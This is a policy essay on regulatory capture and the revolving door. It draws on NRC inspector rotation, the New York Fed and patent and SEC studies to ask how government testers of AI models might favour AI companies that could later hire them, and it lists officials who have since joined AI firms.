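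A new mayor may have changed other things in those schools besides the staff, so replacement might not account for the whole drop. Teaching children also differs from testing AI models, and teachers don't oversee a company they could become too close to. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) recognised in a presentation of their work that turnover can help an organisation by removing entrenched people, though the organisation also loses skills specific to it. The losses were larger in Brazilian schools, but the benefit of removing entrenched people could be greater where officials oversee powerful companies.

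### How long should an inspector stay at one nuclear plant?

Resident inspectors are NRC staff who work full time at a nuclear plant. Nilsen reports that each plant typically has two. The NRC introduced them in 1978 to learn more about conditions at the plants, check the operators' claims for itself and respond faster to an incident.

Congress worried from the start about the closeness that makes this possible. In 1980 the NRC told Congress that, to protect inspectors' objectivity, it was choosing mature inspectors, tightening their code of conduct, keeping them in frequent contact with supervisors elsewhere and limiting a tour at any one plant to three years. It has changed that limit repeatedly since, as Callan and later NRC documents record.

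| When | Longest normal stay at one plant | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's warning that forced moves drove out experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant and a wider pool of experience |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | To save on relocation costs |
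| 2025 | 10 years | Continued trouble filling posts |

Problems with money or recruitment prompted most of the longer limits. The NRC expected the 1998 change to save $1.75 million. By February 2025 the normal range was four to seven years, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025). *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commissioners raised the maximum to ten years that September because of "continued difficulty in staffing resident inspector program positions". They also asked staff to assess later how the change had affected recruitment. The following June, the NRC (2026) made the same change for inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on objectivity.

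It is hard to tell from this history whether the limits protected objectivity. Callan wrote that past experience showed the five-year limit had helped, but he did not compare inspectors early and late in their tours. A fair test would check whether a new inspector finds problems that her predecessor had seen and let pass. Even then, some of the difference might come from fresh eyes rather than the predecessor's favouritism.

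The drawbacks of rotation are easier to see. If it takes two years to learn a plant, a three-year tour gives the NRC one year of full proficiency (a third of the tour), a five-year tour gives it three (three-fifths) and a ten-year tour gives it eight (four-fifths). The early extension from three years to five raised the proficient share by 27 percentage points, while the recent one from seven to ten raises it by only 9.

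GAO objected to compulsory moves because of the time lost to learning and because it thought they were likely to make experienced inspectors quit, so that the NRC would have to recruit and train replacements. In 1983 the NRC estimated that a move cost an inspector about $7,700 on average. GAO accepted that managers should be able to move an individual inspector but thought there were better ways to preserve objectivity than moving everyone by a fixed deadline.

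Many resident inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left their plants long before the five-year limit. In November 1997, junior resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years and senior ones for 2.1. If everyone had stayed for five years, with start dates evenly spread, the average would have been 2.5. The share of inspectors leaving the resident programme each year had doubled from 11 per cent in the 1994 financial year to 22 per cent in 1997. Of the 39 who left in 1997, 22 moved to other NRC jobs and 17 left the agency, only one of them to retire.

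The NRC could not train replacements fast enough. It sent some candidates to plants within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying while working as resident inspectors. If inspectors take two years to become proficient, the formula above suggests that losing 11 per cent of them a year would leave 79 per cent proficient in the long run, while losing 22 per cent would leave only about 60 per cent. A limit on tours does not prevent such losses and can add to them.

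Experience at one plant may also not carry over to another. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former NRC instructor recalled teaching a course on boiling water reactors to a man who had worked on pressurised water reactors for 30 years. Another student did well on boiling water reactors, and the NRC soon sent the student to a plant with the other design. This fits Lewis's finding that bureau chiefs gained from experience in their own bureau but not elsewhere in government. An AI office could make the same mistake by moving a cybersecurity expert to biological risk.

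The NRC also has ways to protect objectivity without relocating inspectors. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, revised in March 2025, requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Managers observe them at work, usually once a year, and must record their objectivity in the annual performance review. Among other things, managers consider whether an inspector checks the operator's information independently and supports findings with facts.

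These rules define objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the company. Senior managers also ask operators for feedback, which can expose an unfair inspector but could also discourage one who is merely strict. Managers therefore have to check whether a complaint is valid before acting on it.

The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out a formal handover process to limit what the agency loses when an inspector moves on. At fuel facilities, the NRC (2026) aims for about three months of overlap between the outgoing inspector and the new one. That is much shorter than the one to two years that GAO thought an inspector needed, but it at least lets the new inspector ask the outgoing one questions.

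The ten-year limit is arriving as other checks on the inspectors weaken. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that would cut its yearly hours of direct inspection by 38 per cent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes reflected the industry's high safety performance. Officials told Nilsen that cuts of about this size would not affect resident inspectors, who live near the plants. The reductions must then fall on visiting inspectors, whose second opinion is most valuable when a resident has been at one plant for a long time.

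### Deference at the New York Fed

The best-known account of supervisors deferring to the companies they examined comes from banking. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest banks in the United States. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, told the Senate that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked him in late spring 2009, after the financial crisis, to study what had gone wrong (Beim, 2014).

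Beim reported that the New York Fed's culture was too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. Some people believed that supervisors had deferred too much to banks and so had been less aggressive in finding and following up on problems. Beim quoted one supervisor in a footnote: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior officers at the New York Fed asked him to remove the quotation, and he refused. He said that they gave no argument and were embarrassed.

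This is stronger evidence than an outside critic's complaint, because the New York Fed commissioned the study itself and its own staff described the problem. But the staff were looking back after a disaster, when earlier caution was bound to look like weakness. Beim's findings, as reported, also did not compare examiners who had spent years at one bank with new arrivals.

The supervisor's remark about three weeks makes long contact a less convincing explanation. A limit of three, five or ten years would not prevent something that sets in during the first month. But the remark is ambiguous, since the supervisor may have been watching new colleagues change or noticing habits that others had formed over many years. If newcomers were changing that fast, they were probably learning deference more from their own office than from the bank. Rotation would then bring the next examiner into the same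 culture.

Beim had earlier worked on how the New York Fed examined banks. He favoured starting with each bank's strategy for making money and the risks it was likely to bring. This approach lets examiners judge a bank's risks in context, but it also requires them to spend a lot of time seeing the business as its managers do, and the managers are the people best placed to explain it.

In 2014, former employees of the New York Fed complained that little had changed, and the senator who opened *Senate Hearing 113-570* said their reports suggested a return to business as usual. Former employees can have grievances, but if their complaints were accurate, the crisis, a new banking law and Beim's report had failed to change the culture in five years.

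### Long service in an office and long assignment to one company

An official can work in an oversight office for twenty years and spend only a few of them on any one company. Most of the benefits Lewis measured came from experience in a bureau, whereas the NRC limits time at a plant. The NRC explicitly sets no limit on how long someone can be a resident inspector or how many plants she can cover, as long as she does the job acceptably.

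The same approach would disrupt staff less in AI oversight than in nuclear safety. A resident inspector usually has to move her family when she changes plants, and GAO feared that this would make people leave. A tester who works from a government office could switch from one developer's models to another's without relocating. Callan noted that project managers at NRC headquarters could likewise change plants without moving home. In 1997 their normal assignment to one plant was three to five years.

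Even so, the office would lose some knowledge of the companies. Suppose again that 15 per cent of a 20-person office leaves each year, and that each tester covers one developer and needs two years to know it well. About 14 people will have two years' service in the office whatever the rotation rule, but how many of them know their current developer well depends on how long the rule lets them cover it.

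| Longest time on one developer | Testers with two years' service in the office | Testers with two years on their current developer |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14 | 14 |
| 10 years | 14 | 13 |
| 7 years | 14 | 12 |
| 4 years | 14 | 8 |

This illustration assumes that testers know nothing about a developer when they switch to it. In practice they would have heard about it from colleagues, and the developers' models have a lot in common, so the loss would be smaller. The illustration also assumes that rotation does not make anyone more likely to leave.

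A seven-year limit does little harm in this example, but it would rarely apply in an office where most people leave much sooner. A four-year limit would affect more people, and the office would need a way to keep its knowledge of each company. It could assign two testers to each developer and replace them two years apart. One of them would then always have at least two years' experience of the company, unless somebody resigned.

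Rotating testers between companies does less to prevent deference to the industry as a whole. There are only a few leading AI developers, and their staff often move between them. A tester reassigned from OpenAI to Google DeepMind may meet former OpenAI employees there, and will hear many of the same arguments about which risks matter. If she already shares the industry's outlook, she will bring it to her new assignment.

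A small office can't always rotate people meaningfully. If it has only one expert on chemical weapons, she will test every developer's models for as long as she stays. She is less likely to become attached to one company than a resident inspector at a single plant, but nobody else in the office can check her work properly. Having a specialist from another agency review her main findings would help more than moving her.

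The closest parallel to a resident inspector would be an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company. That evaluator would see the same engineers every day, and this would be the role with the strongest case for a fixed limit on time with one company, regular work elsewhere, and a handover long enough for a successor to learn the job.

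## Do officials favour companies that may later hire them?

A government tester who hopes for a job at an AI lab might be lenient to please the lab, or unusually strict to show how good she is. Economists have looked for both behaviours among patent examiners, securities lawyers, bank regulators and credit analysts, and found some of each.

### Going easy or showing skill

Economists often call the first kind of behaviour "quid pro quo", a favour in return for a favour. Occasionally officials break the law. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, recount the case of Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official who inflated the price of an aircraft lease from Boeing, her future employer. She pleaded guilty to a felony, and a court gave her nine months in jail. Favouritism can also occur without a deal, because an official who expects to ask a company for a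 job soon may avoid annoying it.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, call the opposing theory the human-capital hypothesis. They take it from economic models that Che and Salant each published in 1995. If companies hire former officials for their expertise, officials who want those jobs have a reason to become experts, and experts do the government's work better. Companies also find it hard to judge an official's ability directly, so they go by her results, and she can impress them by winning difficult cases. In Che's model an agency can gain from letting people leave for industry, even though it loses its best staff, because everybody who hopes to leave works harder first.

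Which theory fits depends on what the company wants from the officials it hires. Officials will build up their technical knowledge if that is what the company wants. If it wants influence over their former colleagues instead, officials will spend their time making friends at work and may treat the company leniently.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a variant of the human-capital account that is less flattering to strict officials. In this "regulatory schooling" view, officials favour complicated rules because understanding them makes officials more valuable to industry. An AI official might push for an elaborate testing procedure that only she and a few colleagues know how to pass. Companies would find her demanding, but the procedure might not make the public any safer.

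### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The most detailed evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. Most inventors pay a law firm to handle their application, and these firms like to recruit former examiners, so many examiners decide applications from firms where they want to work. The cover sheet on each decision names both the examiner and the law firm. A supervisor has to approve the decisions, but *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) describes that approval as mostly a rubber stamp.

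They linked 1,023,669 applications to the examiners who decided them, then used official lists of licensed patent practitioners to identify which examiners had joined which law firms. Examiners who later joined a firm, called leavers below, had decided 7 per cent of the applications and had typically spent only a few years at the office.

Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a simple equation:

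*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

Here *y* is how much protection the examiner grants a firm, and *x* is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms together are how much protection she believes the firm should get: *η* is the part that may be connected with her wish to work there, and *ε* is the part that is not. If *θ* is greater than zero, wanting the job makes her more generous, which is the paper's definition of capture. But *η* can produce the same pattern. An examiner who admires a firm's applications may grant more of them and later apply for a job there without ever having done the firm a favour.

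How the office assigns applications removes part of this problem. Each one goes to a small unit that handles one narrow technology, then almost at random to an examiner in that unit, so examiners can't please a firm by choosing its easiest applications.

The study also accounted for how often each examiner grants applications overall and how often each firm's applications succeed overall. Suppose the office grants 63 of every 100 applications, one examiner grants 5 more than average to every firm, and one firm gets 5 more than average from every examiner. That examiner should then grant the firm about 73. If she grants it 82, her general generosity and the firm's general success can't explain the extra 9.

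Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them, or 8.5 to 11.9 more per 100 applications, depending on the statistical controls. The estimate stayed much the same when the analysis included only firms that had hired at least one examiner.

A patent examiner cannot know which firm will have a vacancy when she wants to leave, so if she is trying to please potential employers, she should be generous to several. Tabakovic and Wollmann assumed that people choose jobs largely by location, so they looked at other firms near each leaver's eventual employer. Leavers granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as that employer.

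The table converts these results into grants per 100 applications. It starts from the average of 63 and accounts for leavers granting about 4.5 more than their colleagues to firms in general. The researchers do not treat this difference as evidence of capture, since leavers may differ from other examiners in many ways.

| Application | Approximate grants per 100 |
|---|---|
| Average for all examiners and firms | 63 |
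| Leaver deciding for a firm in another city | 67 to 68 |
| Leaver deciding for a firm in her later employer's city but another ZIP code | 69 to 71 |
| Leaver deciding for a firm in her later employer's ZIP code | 72 to 75 |
| Leaver deciding for her later employer | 76 to 79 |

The researchers then tested whether examiners were more lenient when more jobs were on offer. Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in a boom year such as 2005 as in a slump such as 2009. Leavers granted their future employers an average of 7.4 extra patents per 100 applications in years of weak private-sector job growth, and 16 in strong years. This difference is hard to explain unless job prospects played a part, because an examiner's honest admiration for a firm should not double when the economy improves. *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, an earlier column by the same researchers, said that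 the leniency disappeared in slumps, but the revised figures show that it roughly halved.

Another test used the location of each examiner's university. Examiners who left tended to get jobs near where they had studied, and while still in government they granted more patents to firms in that area. They had chosen their universities before deciding any applications, so a good experience with a firm's applications cannot explain where they studied. Examiners who stayed at the office did not show this favouritism towards firms near their old universities.

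Affection for a place could still explain some of this. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes research by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen on analysts who rated municipal bonds. Analysts who had moved away from their home state rated its bonds more generously, while those who still lived there rated them more harshly. Kimberly Cornaggia attributed the generosity to happy memories and thought a deliberate exchange of favours was unlikely. Most patent examiners also work far from home, in Virginia, and those who stayed at the patent office should have had happy memories too. But the most homesick examiners may be the most likely to leave, so comparing leavers with stayers does not fully rule out her explanation.

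A firm may also hire an examiner because she happened to treat it well, even if she never thought about working there. This could explain some of the 8.5 to 11.9 extra grants, but it does not explain well the extra grants to neighbouring firms, which did not hire her.

Leniency seems to have lowered the quality of the patents. Economists use citations as a rough measure of an invention's importance, because later patents cite the earlier ones they build on. Patents that leavers granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which is consistent with a lower standard for those applications. Examiners also typically make firms narrow their patents by adding qualifying words to the claims. The shortest independent claim gains about 65 words on average. Leavers required 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words from the firms that later hired them, although errors in the text data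 make this figure less reliable.

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not by themselves justify banning examiners from joining law firms. A ban might deter talented people from joining the patent office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. Overall, patents granted by examiners who left received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, so the office could lose some of its better examiners by trying to remove biased ones. Tabakovic and Wollmann also think explicit deals were rare, and their data do not show that any took place. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

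### Tougher lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

deHaan and colleagues studied trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the research 31 per cent of the lawyers had left for private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC.

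The researchers measured toughness by the size of the damages, whether the SEC referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the company's chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive antagonises an influential person, so an ambitious lawyer who wanted to please industry would avoid it. The researchers could not use the SEC's wins as a measure because 93 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement.

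In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger sums than their colleagues. They were about as likely as their colleagues to have cases with criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer among lawyers who went to firms that specialised in SEC cases. For every additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28 per cent higher, criminal proceedings 6.8 per cent more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4 per cent more likely. If these lawyers had been trying to please future employers, they should have been most lenient when the employer had most to gain from their SEC contacts.

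On some measures, however, SEC lawyers heading for specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those cases, firms may have been hiring for connections as much as for skill.

The main weakness of this research is that it starts after the SEC has filed charges. An SEC lawyer could help a company far more by dropping the investigation, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated but never charged. The researchers looked for leniency in cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop, but found none. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. In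 *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research on whether the revolving door weakens the SEC inconclusive.

The SEC and patent studies also measured different things. deHaan and colleagues measured a lawyer's average toughness across her cases, and they state that they cannot tell whether individual lawyers favoured particular employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how an examiner treated the firm that later hired her. An official could be tough on average and still be lenient towards one company.

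### Bank regulators and credit analysts

Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online CVs of current and former American bank regulators, covering 25 years. They found that more regulators moved to banks when enforcement was strict, even when they compared states within the same year. If regulators were lenient in order to get jobs at banks, fewer should have moved at those times. The researchers took the result as evidence against quid pro quo and in favour of the schooling view.

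They also called their test "admittedly naïve", with good reason, because it counts how many people left but does not connect any of them with a decision. Strict enforcement makes banks want advice from former regulators, but they may hire lenient ones as readily as tough ones. Amit Seru, a co-author, also suggested to Chicago Booth that banks might hire away the most capable regulators to weaken oversight. In that case the public would lose even though the official had behaved well throughout.

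The same CVs show how hard it is to keep good staff. About 88 per cent of the people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for three years or more, but only 64 per cent of those who started two decades later did, and the most educated people left soonest.

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts who left to work for a company they rated had first inflated its rating by an average of 0.18 to 0.23 of a grade. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that this is small, roughly a tenth of the usual spread in ratings.

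Elisabeth Kempf's study of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's helps explain the conflicting results. According to Emery and Faccio, she found in 2020 that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. But being lenient towards a particular bank also made an analyst more likely to get a job there. She had few examples of analysts rating their future employers, and told Chicago Booth that the revolving door might do more good than harm. The patent results fit the same pattern, since patents granted by examiners who later left were better than average except when the applicant was a future or likely employer. Hope of a job may therefore improve an official's work in general while biasing a small but important part of it.

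Officials may also begin to favour industry only near the end of their tenure. Cohen's 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, found that commissioners later hired by industry had supported it less than others did, but voted for it more often in their final year, as Lucca and colleagues report. An official can build a reputation for toughness over several years and soften only when she starts looking for a job.

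Emery and Faccio covered much more of the US government. They examined the careers of 1.9 million people in senior company posts and identified those who had worked at any of 258 federal agencies. They found no general sign that companies received fewer fines or more government contracts before hiring an official. Officials tended to move when their agency was issuing more fines than usual.

Companies that hired officials just after presidential elections, however, had received unusually few fines and unusually many contracts before the moves. Political appointees know in advance when they may lose their posts in an election, so they have more reason than most officials to please a future employer. The paper describes this evidence as circumstantial. It also notes that many of the former officials in its data may have had too little power to do anyone a favour, which would hide favouritism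 by the few who could.

### Why a count of job moves does not show bias

Critics of the revolving door often rely on the number of officials who go to work for industry. A well-known figure comes from Bien and Prasad's (2016) study of medical reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. According to Emery and Faccio, the study found that 15 of 55 reviewers who assessed cancer drugs between 2001 and 2010 later worked for the drug industry as employees or consultants.

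That is 27 per cent, enough to raise the question of bias, but the count can't answer it because it leaves out what the reviewers decided. If the 15 and the other 40 had both approved 80 per cent of the drugs they reviewed, and the 15 had treated their future employers no more favourably than other companies, there would be no sign of bias, even though more than a quarter had moved. If only one of the 55 had moved, but she had first approved a dangerous drug for the company that hired her, the share would fall to 2 per cent while the harm could be much greater.

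The timing of a job move can suggest favouritism, but it isn't enough to prove it either. In 2001 the SEC dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and its enforcement director, Richard Walker, took a job at the bank a few months later. Chicago Booth cites this as a case that looks bad without proving anything. The SEC may have had good reason to drop the inquiry. To find out, someone would need to compare it with similar inquiries into banks that did not hire an SEC official.

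### Would AI testers behave like patent examiners?

AI oversight resembles the patent office in some ways that matter here and the SEC in others.

There are only a few leading AI labs, so a tester who offends one loses a large share of her possible employers, whereas a patent examiner or SEC lawyer can choose among dozens of law firms. Patent examiners were lenient towards likely employers as well as actual ones, so a tester who would be happy at any of the labs might be lenient towards them all. A tester who wants to join a particular lab could also be unfairly harsh on its rivals. Chicago Booth reports research by Ben Lourie on equity analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. In the year before they left for industry, they gave their future employers more favourable forecasts and downgraded those companies' competitors.

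The gap between government and industry pay is larger in AI than in patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that patent examiners earn about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, and that the jobs they leave for pay about $100,000 to $160,000. Many technical jobs at AI labs pay over $100,000 a year more than the top of the federal pay scale, before counting any shares. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann argued that their results probably understate the problem at many other agencies, because the patent pay gap is narrow. That is plausible, but a larger gap mainly makes a government tester want the lab job more, and she may try to get it by impressing the lab with her skill rather than by favouring it.

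A patent examiner can give a firm something valuable almost on her own. Testers at the American centre cannot approve or block a model, so their discretion is limited to smaller choices, which may include how many times to try to break a safeguard, which failures to follow up, and whether to call a result serious or moderate. Managers will find these choices hard to check without repeating the work. Senior officials can do a company much bigger favours, and Emery and Faccio's findings on elections suggest that the risk is greatest among political appointees near the end of an administration.

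Unpublished findings weaken the human-capital account in one respect. An SEC lawyer's victories are public, so any law firm can see how good she is. But if a government office keeps its report on a model private, the company that built the model may be the only potential employer that reads it. Being tough then does little for the tester's reputation with other labs, and the lab that can judge her work has a reason to resent it.

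Whether a developer resents an unfavourable finding probably depends on the consequences. A private report that a model's safeguards are easy to break can help the developer repair them before the public finds out, and it shows the tester's skill to engineers who might hire her. A report that leads the government to delay a launch, or the European Commission to impose a fine, is much less welcome. The human-capital account, in which officials attract job offers by showing their skill, may therefore describe voluntary testing fairly well but become less accurate as governments attach penalties to the results. If so, giving an office stronger powers would also make it more important to protect its staff from the temptation to favour possible future employers.

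None of these arguments shows how large the effect is. Patent examiners granted their future employers 8 to 12 more patents per 100 applications, but we can't assume that AI testers would give theirs that many more favourable reports per 100.

### What a study of AI testers would need

A comparable study would need to connect three kinds of records. The first would list every evaluation, with the testers' names, the developer, the tests they ran, their draft and final conclusions, and any decision to cancel or postpone the work. Drafts and cancellations could reveal favours at an early stage, which the SEC research could not detect. The second would be career histories of all testers, including those who stayed. The third would be a later check on whether the findings were right. The patent research used citations for this. For AI models, researchers could count the serious flaws that a tester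 missed and others found after release.

Researchers could probably assemble many of the career histories from public CVs, as Lucca and colleagues did for bank regulators. Governments and developers hold most of the records of who tested what and what they found. None of the studies described above covers AI offices, and it is unclear whether anyone has linked career histories to testing records for staff at these offices.

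Even complete records might not reveal favouritism, because the offices do so few evaluations. Suppose testers normally reach a favourable conclusion in 67 of every 100 evaluations and favouritism raises this to 77. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need a little over 300 evaluations of testers' future employers and as many of other developers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The American centre had completed just over 40 evaluations of all kinds when it announced its 2026 agreements. Offices also assign models to testers by expertise, so the researcher would lack the near-random assignment that made the patent study convincing.

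An office could learn more from a small number of cases by having a second specialist score the same test results without knowing which company built the model or what the first tester concluded. Using the same results would keep differences between models from distorting the comparison. If testers who later joined a lab had consistently scored its models more leniently than the second specialist did, that would be evidence of favouritism. Hiding the company's identity would be difficult because a model's style often reveals it. The second specialist also could not be someone who wanted a job at the same lab.

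## Which officials have joined AI companies, and what do the companies gain?

By August 2026, OpenAI had hired 22 former senior Biden administration officials, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9, according to the Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group. The group put the total for the AI industry at over 100. Most of the officials it describes by name had worked on defence, diplomacy, homeland security or computer chips, and none had tested AI models. Only a few people are known to have moved from a government testing office to an AI lab.

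### The count of Biden officials

The Revolving Door Project launched its list on 3 August with 98 names. Its staff searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority from job titles and the scope of each person's work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026).

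Besides companies that build models, the group's definition of the AI industry includes chip makers, lobbying groups, venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI startups, and consulting firms with clients in the industry. Fewer than half of the officials, 45, went to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Some of the others may have little contact with the companies that government testers examine.

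The list also can't show how likely officials were to join the industry, because the search started with people who had already joined. One hundred people would be 5 per cent of senior officials who left the Biden administration if 2,000 left, or 2 per cent if 5,000 did. Either figure would need a comparison, such as the share who went to banks or law firms, or the share of an earlier administration's officials who joined the fastest-growing industry of the time. AI companies have been hiring quickly, and a growing industry will hire more former officials even if it has no special interest in influence.

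The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) argues that a future Democratic administration should keep the former officials it lists out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. That aim explains why the list covers only one administration. It also gives the group a reason to define the industry broadly, since a longer list makes a stronger case. The individual entries are easier to trust than the total because anyone can check them against public biographies.

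Former officials hold very different jobs at AI companies. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, so she deals with her former employer. Joel Meyer set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Steven Schram, who held several posts at the State Department, manages a child safety project at Meta, a job in which his diplomatic contacts are probably less useful.

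### Officials from the Trump administrations

AI companies have recruited Republicans too. Dean Ball advised the White House on AI in 2025 and was a main author of President Trump's AI Action Plan. He joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, and reports to the chief strategy officer, according to The Next Web (2026). The team studies the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs and how labs should relate to governments. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), Ball said he would focus on OpenAI's policy on advanced AI and its internal governance. In Axios' view, OpenAI gains someone who knows government. Axios also noted that he often criticised both the industry and the government in public.

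Chris Liddell was deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term. He joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, after a public quarrel between the company and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* connected the appointment with those tensions. Liddell had been out of government for five years, so he could tell Anthropic more about how a Trump White House works than about the current administration's plans.

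Some former officials who work with AI companies are harder to count because they would not appear on a list of employees and directors. Harrison Fields, a former press aide to Trump, works with Anthropic but told The Daily Beast that he was not on its staff and did not lobby for it (*Donald Trump’s MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*). Anthropic also has an advisory council on national security. According to the company, its first members included Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

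AI advisers were leaving the White House for various destinations in 2026. Sacks moved to a presidential advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, also planned to leave. In October 2026, CNBC listed Lind and Sihao Huang, another former official, among the people who had gone from Trump's administrations to AI companies.

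### From the testing centre to the labs

Elizabeth Kelly oversaw the US institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. She left the government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic in March, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. She is Head of Beneficial Deployments, a job that Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes as making sure that AI benefits humanity.

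Kelly knew how the institute planned to test models and what it had agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Some of that knowledge soon went out of date, because the new administration changed the office's purpose in June 2025 and later renegotiated the agreements with both companies. The original agreements are no sign that she had favoured her future employer, since OpenAI got one on the same day as Anthropic. Her new job does not appear to involve dealing with government testers.

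Paul Christiano, by contrast, joined OpenAI's governing body without leaving the government. He became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024 and was later a senior technical adviser at its successor, CAISI. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business and owns a large stake in it. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

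News reports disagreed about which roles he had taken and left. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but was still an adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation's official notice is clearer. It lists him as a full member of the foundation's board, a non-voting observer on the company's board, and still an adviser at CAISI. At CAISI, he recuses himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

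That recusal is broad, but it deprives the government of much of Christiano's expertise. Evaluating advanced models, including their national security risks, was a large part of his work at the centre, and he can no longer do it even though he remains on staff. It is unclear whether the recusal also stops him from working on general testing standards, which would apply to OpenAI along with every other developer.

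Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Financial News reported that he also served on the trust that oversees Anthropic until he entered government in 2024. Few people without such ties could have done his government job, because most of the expertise was in the labs and in nonprofits close to them.

### Britain, France and California

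Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, now advises Anthropic. Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, stepped down as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, on 7 September 2026 and joined Anthropic, according to Financial News. Clifford had represented Sunak in preparations for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. George Osborne, Chancellor of the Exchequer until 2016, joined OpenAI to lead its programme for national governments.

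Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral AI, the country's leading model developer, when it started in 2023. Later that year, the French government resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, as Mistral wanted it to. O's influence could explain that position, but so could the government's wish to protect a promising French company.

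In California, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. The law protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to report on their safety standards and incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Cuéllar joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026 and later became the company's first chief global affairs officer, responsible for relations with governments. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reported both the appointment and his part in the law.

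Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which creates work for the company, so hiring Cuéllar does not look like a reward for lenient treatment. The hire could still be good for business, since such rules can favour large companies.

The gap between a government post and a company post affects what the company gains, because inside knowledge and contacts become outdated. In the cases with the clearest dates, the gap ranged from zero to five years.

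| Person | Government post, and when it ended | Company role, and when it began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff, January 2021 | Anthropic director, February 2026 | Five years |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser, 2025 | Head of an OpenAI policy team, July 2026 | At least six months |
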